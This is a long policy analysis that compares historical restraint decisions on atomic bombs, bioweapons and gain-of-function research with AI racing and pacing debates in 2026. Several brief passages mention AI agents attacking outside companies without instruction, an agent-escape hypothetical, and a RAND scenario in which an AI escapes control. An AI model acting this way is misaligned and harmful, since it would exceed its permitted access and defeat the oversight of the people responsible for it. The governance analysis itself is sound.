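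In spring 1969, Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review at the request of the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies wrote a paper setting out the options, with arguments for and against. Nixon's science advisers studied the question separately. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, sent him papers arguing against the weapons.

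The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to make and use biological weapons. The options paper included their view, and they could defend it at the National Security Council meeting on 18 November. Laird disagreed with them, so they lacked the ally their predecessors had in Johnson in 1950. A week later, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

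If Nixon had asked Truman's question, whether the Soviet Union could make the weapon, the answer would again have been yes. He reached the opposite decision because his advisers thought biological weapons had little military value. Wind and weather made them unpredictable, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Poorer countries might also learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1949 the committee had made a similar argument about retaliation, but Truman's advisers had not accepted it.

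Restraint was also easier because Nixon did not try to ban everything at once. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and the military could still use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. This looks like the kind of compromise Allison would expect, although the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic and personal factors as well as bureaucratic ones. The announcement did not make clear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Nixon banned toxins in February 1970 after another review.

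The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and continued only defensive research. In 1975, however, Senate investigators found that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. Such an order is therefore not enough unless someone checks that agencies have followed it.

Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has reported that American double agents had told Moscow that the United States was also continuing its programme in secret. If Soviet leaders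 believed this, the deception may have encouraged them to cheat.

The American example failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the United States still avoided the cost and danger of running its own, and it kept a deterrent that did not depend on such weapons. When a rival cheats, the safety of restraint depends mostly on whether a country can defend itself without the thing it gives up.

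### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–17

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities. The controversial ones make it more infectious or deadly, usually to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two laboratories revealed that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year. In summer 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and another sent out a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous strain.

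On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals when spread through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. The pause did not cover other viruses, privately funded work or foreign laboratories that received no American money. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, later let 10 of them continue.

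This debate was much more open than the other three. A board of outside experts advised the government, the National Academies held two public meetings, and scientists on both sides gave evidence. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages. The firm could compare the risks of different experiments better than it could estimate the chance of an accident, because laboratories had published so little about their mistakes.

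Some critics thought that scientists and funders with an interest in the research had too much influence. Virologists complained that the pause was so broad that it stopped useful work, such as developing mice that could catch MERS and be used to test vaccines. The exemptions dealt with some of these complaints, but they also let the organisation funding the work decide how far the pause applied. In 2016, for example, the NIH agreed that the pause did not cover a plan to combine bat coronaviruses, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH later said that the viruses in that project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

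The pause ended in December 2017, more than three years after it began. Under the new rules, funders had to send a government panel any proposal they expected to produce an especially dangerous pandemic virus. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. These criteria contained no numbers, so two careful panels could have reached opposite decisions about the same experiment.

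The panel also worked in secret. The public learned from the journal *Science* in 2019 that the panel had approved two flu projects the year before. Funders referred only a handful of projects to it in the first few years. In 2023, government auditors criticised the rules for not explaining when a funder should expect a dangerous result. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another funding pause while officials wrote new rules. The public process produced a more thorough debate than Truman's, but the government did not keep the decisions open to the public afterwards.

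### Wrong estimates of rivals

Fear of a rival can drive a race even when the rival is far behind or has stopped. The table gives three American examples.

| Episode | What officials or advisers feared | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| The German atomic bomb, 1939–44 | Germany might build one first | Germany had given up on a large-scale effort in 1942 |
| The missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s | American intelligence counted 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 |
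| Team B, 1976 | The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 |

Bundy writes in The New York Review of Books that a "false fear" of Hitler's plans spurred Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable at first, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. But in late 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers showing that Germany had no bomb, and the American project still continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because its original purpose had disappeared. Few others seem to have reconsidered, perhaps because the bomb by then had other purposes, including use in the war with Japan.

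During the debate over a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union, the Air Force usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and it stood to receive much of the money for American ones. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that it did not exist, but his government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In the Team B experiment, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts challenge the agency's analysts by examining the same intelligence. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, was made up of people who already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and it reached the same conclusion. It treated the lack of evidence for a new submarine-detection system as a sign that the Soviet Union might have hidden one. The panel's defenders reply that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile-building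 in the 1960s. A challenge of this kind would be fairer with a second outside panel that suspected the opposite error.

Officials have also underestimated rivals. American intelligence missed most of the Soviet troops in Cuba and much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. So a government or company can't correct its estimates by always assuming the rival is weaker than it looks. It can ask what it would do if the rival were twice as far ahead as estimated, or half as far, and prefer a plan that works in both cases.

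### What four cases can show

In all three presidential decisions, the result depended heavily on which options reached the president. Truman chose between two options because nobody had worked out a third, Kennedy had time to hear the case for a blockade, and Nixon could give up one class of weapons while keeping another. Bargaining explains many details, such as the exceptions for tear gas and the wording of Acheson's draft, but it explains less about the main choice, which the president made himself.

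Leaders also found restraint easier when they thought they would lose little by it. Nixon gave up weapons his advisers considered nearly useless, and Kennedy could still bomb Cuba if the blockade failed. Most of the scientists affected in the gain-of-function case could work on something else. An AI company that pauses its most valuable product is in a harder position, more like Truman's.

These four decisions are weak evidence for any general rule. All are famous American cases, and three come from the Cold War. Historians know how each turned out, so they can easily mistake a lucky decision for a good one. The cases also differ in so many ways that some pattern is bound to appear. Suppose a researcher tries to explain why only Truman chose to race, and checks ten yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the decisions. If yes and no are equally likely, each feature has a 1 in 8 chance of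 separating Truman's decision from the other three, and the chance that at least one of the ten will is about 74%.

A better study would list many decisions about dangerous technology, including obscure ones, before looking at their results. The list would need to include weapons that officials quietly dropped, which probably left fewer records and attracted fewer historians.

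## How do governments now argue about AI racing, pauses and escalation?

On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating American policy on AI. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second would increase the danger from adversaries and coming first would make the dangers easier to address. Truman's advisers would have recognized this reasoning. The remark covers two premises of the argument for racing, but it doesn't address how close China is or whether China would slow down if the United States did.

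### Who shapes the American decision

Trump makes the main decision, and he has rejected a slowdown. He argues that it could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, Khaleej Times reports. Prosecuting people doesn't help with models that break into other companies without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's did in July. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling. He also vowed to block any global regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

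Several people and agencies around him control parts of the policy. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, speaks for the administration on its AI talks with China. The Commerce Department decides which AI chips American companies may export. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models the government should review. Two advisers from the industry were also still involved in October. They were the investor David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who was chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November.

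Congress could pass a law limiting AI training, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, counted at least 54 Democratic senators and 252 representatives, with some races undecided. On that count, Democrats would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and 38 in the House. They can hold hearings and subpoena documents without Republican votes, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration.

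### The camps in the Republican Party

Sacks and other technology investors treat AI as a contest for world markets. They want few rules at home and generous chip exports, so that other countries come to depend on American technology. Republicans who worry more about China's armed forces also want to win, but they would deny China the chips.

A populist wing wants limits on the companies themselves. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have required a federal evaluation of advanced models before developers deployed them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public statement that year calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The wing's one clear success came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws,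 though many of those senators were defending their states' powers rather than asking for slower development.

Voter support gives this wing some leverage. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

The most visible argument inside the administration is about chips. According to an Associated Press report relayed by HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November, Commerce announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese firms might use them in data centres. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States. Trump had put off tougher limits, and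 said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Neither side proposes that American companies slow down, so the dispute is only about how to race.

### The process a president is supposed to use

American presidents have a formal process for hearing such disagreements. Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947, and since 1989 most presidents have put three levels of committee beneath it. Officials from the departments concerned write a paper on the options. The second-ranking officials in those departments test the paper and send weak parts back. Cabinet secretaries then try to agree, and any remaining dispute goes to the president. The national security adviser runs the process, much like George's custodian.

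If a pause were proposed, the intelligence agencies would estimate how far China lags behind, the Treasury would estimate the cost of pausing, and the NSA would report on whether spies could steal the model. The president would see their disagreements together, instead of hearing only from the last adviser to reach him.

Trump has relied on this process less than most recent presidents did. In May 2025, he removed his national security adviser, gave the job temporarily to Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state, and sharply reduced the council's staff. His main order on frontier models requires officials to consult the national security adviser about defending civilian government networks. But its section on reviewing models lists the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department among those to consult, and not the national security adviser.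 Officials may still discuss the subject at NSC meetings, whose records usually stay secret for years.

A small circle can decide faster than the full process, which can take months to produce a vague compromise. But if everyone in the circle has the same view of China, nobody is responsible for bringing the president a different one.

### The voluntary model review

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, covers models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials develop classified tests of those abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

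Trump had delayed signing the order because he feared that parts of it could slow American companies, according to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, an account on a little-known site. If so, fear of China influenced even a voluntary review.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework by 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials planned to show it only to a select group of companies. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

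Semafor's *View* agrees with critics that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this reading, the review mostly gives the government a head start on new hacking tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to withhold how many models the government has reviewed and how often a developer changed its plans afterwards.

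The review also doesn't cover much of what went wrong in 2026. A test of hacking ability might have missed the behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The 30-day period comes just before release, so a company can train a model and use it internally for months before the period begins. Developers may ask about a model during development, but they don't have to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

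On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. The new term covers everything the old legal definition did, including ordinary chatbots, but researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Readers of official American statements on superintelligence therefore have to work out which meaning is intended.

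Clayton's group, the Super Intelligence Force, takes its name from this order. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the force must coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, protect Americans' interests, and manage the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

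Clayton shares the leadership with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, though other reports name only the four leaders. The administration does not appear to have announced a budget or staff size.

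None of the four is an AI researcher. Clayton is a lawyer who helped set up a cybersecurity practice at his old firm, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That firm and Brockman were the main early funders of the super PAC Leading the Future.

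The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. If the period began on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the force will also study how companies and agencies report AI breaches.

The Super Intelligence Force had no stated power over companies at its launch and no role in enforcing the accord that six of them had just signed, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Clayton pointed to finance as a model because regulators there worked with banks to develop ways to measure risk. But large American banks can't opt out of the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and the administration has not offered a similar requirement for AI companies.

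So far, the clearest activity connected with the force has been at the Justice Department, which announced its own task force on 5 November. This task force will be the force's main contact in the department. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate AI cases and recommend enforcement priorities. Prosecutors should notify it, when asked, before opening an investigation or bringing charges involving AI. Its purpose is to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing American AI, and it has no duty to consider how fast companies should develop AI.

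Clayton's two jobs also conflict. He oversees the intelligence agencies that estimate how far behind China is, but as head of the force he is also supposed to keep America ahead, and an estimate that China was two years behind would weaken the case for hurrying. The Air Force had a similar conflict during the missile gap. Nothing suggests that Clayton has distorted an estimate, but a president who wants an honest one should not have to get it from the person responsible for keeping America ahead.

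### What outsiders can know about China

In China, the party's top leaders, headed by Xi Jinping, set the direction. A party commission created in 2023 oversees science and technology. The planning agency promotes investment, and the industry ministry is responsible for manufacturers and telecoms. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates what companies offer the public.

China's Cyberspace Administration can hold back the release of many generative AI services, a power that no American agency has. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register these services before offering them to the Chinese public. But the rules are largely about content and exempt research that does not offer services to the public, so they would not obviously stop a training run.

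Chinese leaders have encouraged both speed and caution. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response to AI risks. Four months later, the government published a plan to put AI into most of the economy that aims for over 70% use of new AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027. Some prominent scientists want firmer limits, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who signed the same statement on superintelligence as Bannon.

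In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's speech the same day. Xi's call for human control does not commit China to slowing down. Amodei has argued that coordinated pacing would preserve America's lead, which gives Beijing an obvious reason to refuse it. Chinese leaders might prefer a common safety standard to a freeze, particularly if the United States relaxed its chip controls in return.

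This evidence is much thinner than that from Washington. Official summaries of meetings show what leaders want people to hear. Scholars who speak at foreign conferences may have little influence, and officials who favour a pause would take a risk by telling a reporter. Chinese companies have little reason to publicise disagreements with the state. Foreign analysts can learn more from actions, such as building data centres or refusing to register a powerful model. Even these are hard to interpret, because a slow launch could come from caution or a shortage of chips.

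### Who could order a halt?

No American law clearly lets an official stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. Trump could try to use emergency powers, but the company would probably sue. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might lead to a court order limiting training before any federal decision limits it.

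British ministers would turn to the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers but cannot block the models. In a severe emergency, ministers could issue temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and a court could consider whether existing powers would have been enough. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most other frontier development happens abroad.

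The European Commission has a clearer power to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission's AI Office investigates, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model. An alert lets outside experts reach the regulator without a company's permission, though it doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

| Government | Who could order a halt | Main advice | Main limit |
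|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President, through contested emergency powers; courts in individual cases | NSA, Treasury, Commerce, Super Intelligence Force | No law written for stopping a training run |
| China | Party leadership; Cyberspace Administration for public releases | Ministries, party commissions, selected scholars | Reasons seldom become public |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, in a severe emergency | AI Security Institute, cybersecurity agencies | High legal threshold; most training happens elsewhere |
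| European Union | Commission, for models on its market | AI Office, scientific panel | Little control over research inside foreign companies |

### The US–China channel and dialogue

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

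Bessent said on 10 November that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel is narrower and more urgent, because it would be used to send a warning when something had already gone wrong.

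Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Press accounts do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the governments met their deadline. The leaders could talk again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which both are expected to attend, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

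Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because an officer who approves an AI system's target after three seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

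An incident channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Chinese hospitals. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, send technical details that would help the hospitals block the agents, and say when the company had shut them down. Beijing might not believe the explanation, especially since a government could use the same excuse to cover a real attack. Logs that Chinese engineers could check would be more convincing than an assurance.

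A government can use a hotline to warn another government about an AI incident only if it has heard about the incident itself and the other side answers. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, which is far too slow for a hotline. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

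The two countries have kept escalating their rivalry over chips since the summit. Beijing threatened countermeasures against the November export rule, and the trade truce between the two sides expires on 10 January 2027. A channel could prevent a misunderstanding if both sides keep it open through such disputes, but either could close it to show anger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to restrain a race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain overwhelming power. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

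A state that felt threatened could first spy on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb it. If both governments expected this, neither would gain by rushing towards superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that states were already roughly in this position. To make the situation more stable, they wanted governments to spell out which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals enough information to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice it and might respond with sabotage.

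Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence might consist of a better algorithm on a few researchers' computers. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a rival makes a real bid for dominance. If spies would detect a real bid 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of other years, only 64% of alarms would be correct, and a state that attacked after every alarm would hit an ordinary project more than a third of the time.

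Sabotage might also achieve too little. A developer can copy a model's weights to another site and spread training across several data centres. If each attack delayed a rival by three months, a two-year delay would take eight attacks. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of starting a war, the eight together would have about a 34% chance of starting one.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied that deterrence doesn't require certainty, and that the alternatives look worse. Even a moderate risk of losing a huge project might make a government hesitate to start it. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city. But this reply supports deterrence against large, visible projects much better than against small ones. The incidents of 2026 add another problem, since a company whose training run failed, or whose agents attacked outsiders, might blame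 a foreign saboteur for its own mistake.

MAIM is most persuasive as a warning against a secret national project. It is less persuasive as a plan for controlling the pace of AI, because it relies on governments making repeated attacks without misjudging one another, and on spies recognising a danger that researchers can't measure.

### Simulated races and crises

Researchers ask officials and experts to play out an AI race because nobody can rerun a real one. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams of players represent governments and AI companies. The teams choose what to research, which policies to adopt and whom to cooperate with, while facilitators decide what happens as AI becomes more powerful.

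In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described facilitators' observations from 43 simulation games over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Theft of AI technology could quickly erase a lead, and unexpected crises sometimes changed a game's direction.

These findings match many people's fears about the real world, which is a reason to be cautious about them. The facilitators are experts on AI risk who helped design the game and decided the consequences of players' actions. A game whose rules make racing dangerous will usually show that racing is dangerous. The players' behaviour is better evidence than the outcomes, because nobody told them to race.

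RAND runs exercises closer to a government meeting, in which participants play the senior members of the NSC on the day after a disaster involving advanced AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), cyberattacks hit American infrastructure, and the players don't know who or what is behind them. Their response depended heavily on who or what they blamed. They considered retaliating against a foreign state, but if they thought an AI system had escaped control, they needed ways to shut it down and might need that same state's help.

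This suggests that governments should invest before a crisis in ways to identify the source of an attack and communicate with rivals. The exercise can't show what a president would do, because the players faced no voters and no real deaths. Its findings are also observations from discussion, not a measured comparison.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing one feature of a game at a time. For example, if 50% of games without an incident channel ended in conflict, compared with 20% of games with one, an experiment would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running these games would cost far less than building one data centre, but the total of about 78 is nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising study covered.

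### What these governments would need to change

When a president is deciding whether to race, people who are not responsible for winning should estimate how far behind the rival is. In the United States, analysts could give the estimate to the president and Congress at the same time, as a range with written dissents, without first clearing it with the Super Intelligence Force. Two outside panels with opposite suspicions about China could test the estimate, which would avoid the one-sidedness of Team B.

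Governments also have to prepare options between racing at full speed and stopping unilaterally. One would be a reciprocal limit on the largest training runs, with inspections of chips and data centres. American and Chinese officials might each conclude that the other side would cheat, but they can't weigh that risk without estimating how large a violation inspectors would miss and how long it would take to matter.

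A government that decides to stop a run needs the power to do it. Congress could let a named official order a 14-day halt after a serious incident, and require a court to approve any extension. A president could abuse such a law to punish a company he disliked or help one he favoured. Published criteria for a halt, a short time limit and court review would reduce that danger but not remove it. The official would also need technical staff who could tell an escaped model from a false alarm, and AI companies can easily outbid the government for such people.

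Finally, companies would have to tell the government about dangerous incidents within hours, including those during training. Officials in Washington and Beijing could then practice using the incident channel every few months with invented accidents. A rehearsal might reveal, before a real attack, that the person answering the phone has no authority to share a log.

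## How do internal views become public commitments, and do those hold?

After a company's leaders settle an argument about slowing down, they usually tell outsiders only part of what they decided. They may promise less than their staff wanted, or more than the company later delivers. Governments have made promises to rivals for much longer than AI companies have, and research on how governments bargain helps explain both kinds of promise.

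### Why leaders bind themselves in public

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A negotiator has to reach a deal with the other side and also get people at home to accept it. The deals that people at home would accept form a "win-set", and the two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose Anthropic's staff and investors would accept a joint pause of 2 to 8 weeks, and OpenAI's would accept 6 to 12. The companies could then agree on a pause of 6 to 8 weeks. If Anthropic's investors refused anything over 5 weeks, there would be no deal, even if both chief executives wanted one.

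In September, the slowdown terms that Amodei offered Washington gave Beijing a reason to refuse. He reassured Americans that companies in democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, and he wanted to keep export controls on chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called this an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump rejected a slowdown anyway, because "whoever wins AI wins".

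The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by removing their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. OpenAI made a promise that looked similar in its 2018 Charter, but it kept the option to continue competing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the Charter's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and nobody can force it to keep the promise.

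James Fearon introduced the idea of audience costs in 1994. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home, so rivals have more reason to believe a public threat than a private one. David Sacks tried to create an audience cost for AI companies in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know their talk was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

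Audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face for backing down from a commitment, are easier to find in surveys than in history. In a 2007 experiment by Michael Tomz, disapproval among Americans was about 16 percentage points higher for an imaginary president who threatened to intervene abroad and then backed down than for one who stayed out from the start. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders in real crises rarely expose themselves to this disapproval, because they keep their threats vague. AI companies can likewise word their promises vaguely.

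### From the July letter to the November essays

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Their only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

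The employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to slow AI development later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated their request by reporting that they had urged the government to slow development. thezvi thinks the more limited request helped the organisers attract signers who disagreed about when to act, or whether to act at all. Employees who already wanted a slowdown gave up that demand in exchange for more signatures.

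Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic (about a tenth of its workforce as of November), 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In all, 267 signers kept their names off the public list. Some of the bosses also signed, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

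The companies' replies were weaker than the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Google said it was committed to developing AI safely but did not mention pacing, and Meta declined to comment.

In early September, Altman told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could potentially pace its own development, perhaps together with several other companies, though some might not agree. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributes this to people who asked not to be named. It went a little further than the letter, because OpenAI might now slow down without waiting for the government. But Altman gave no date or amount and was speaking in private, so OpenAI could have done nothing afterwards without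 breaking a promise. Pachocki was bolder in public, and hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, set out three steps. Anthropic committed to only one of them on its own, giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, which would let outsiders watch its pace. Amodei left the slowdown itself to agreements between companies and between governments, so Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. The access commitment was still the first promise since July that named an action outsiders could check.

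Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but wrote that the details "need working through". Neither Musk nor Hassabis committed his company to anything in the posts Berkowitz quotes.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord extended the promise of outside scrutiny to Google, Meta and xAI. But press accounts mention no limit on the pace of development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle"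 AI. An agreement that needed the approval of six companies and this president was very unlikely to include such a limit. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, dismisses it as self-regulation.

OpenAI then used the accord to lower expectations of Altman's pledge. As thezvi noticed, when OpenAI announced its four outside assessors on 16 November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge. The assessors got far less access than employees have. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which Altman's short post lacked, and the assessors can hold the company to them.

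On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and its 14-day wait, and asked Congress for a law. The wait is the only promise to slow down in this sequence that has a set length and applies to every future frontier model.

Altman and Brockman replied the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. This promise is as vague as Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely, though no company had made a stronger-sounding one that year.

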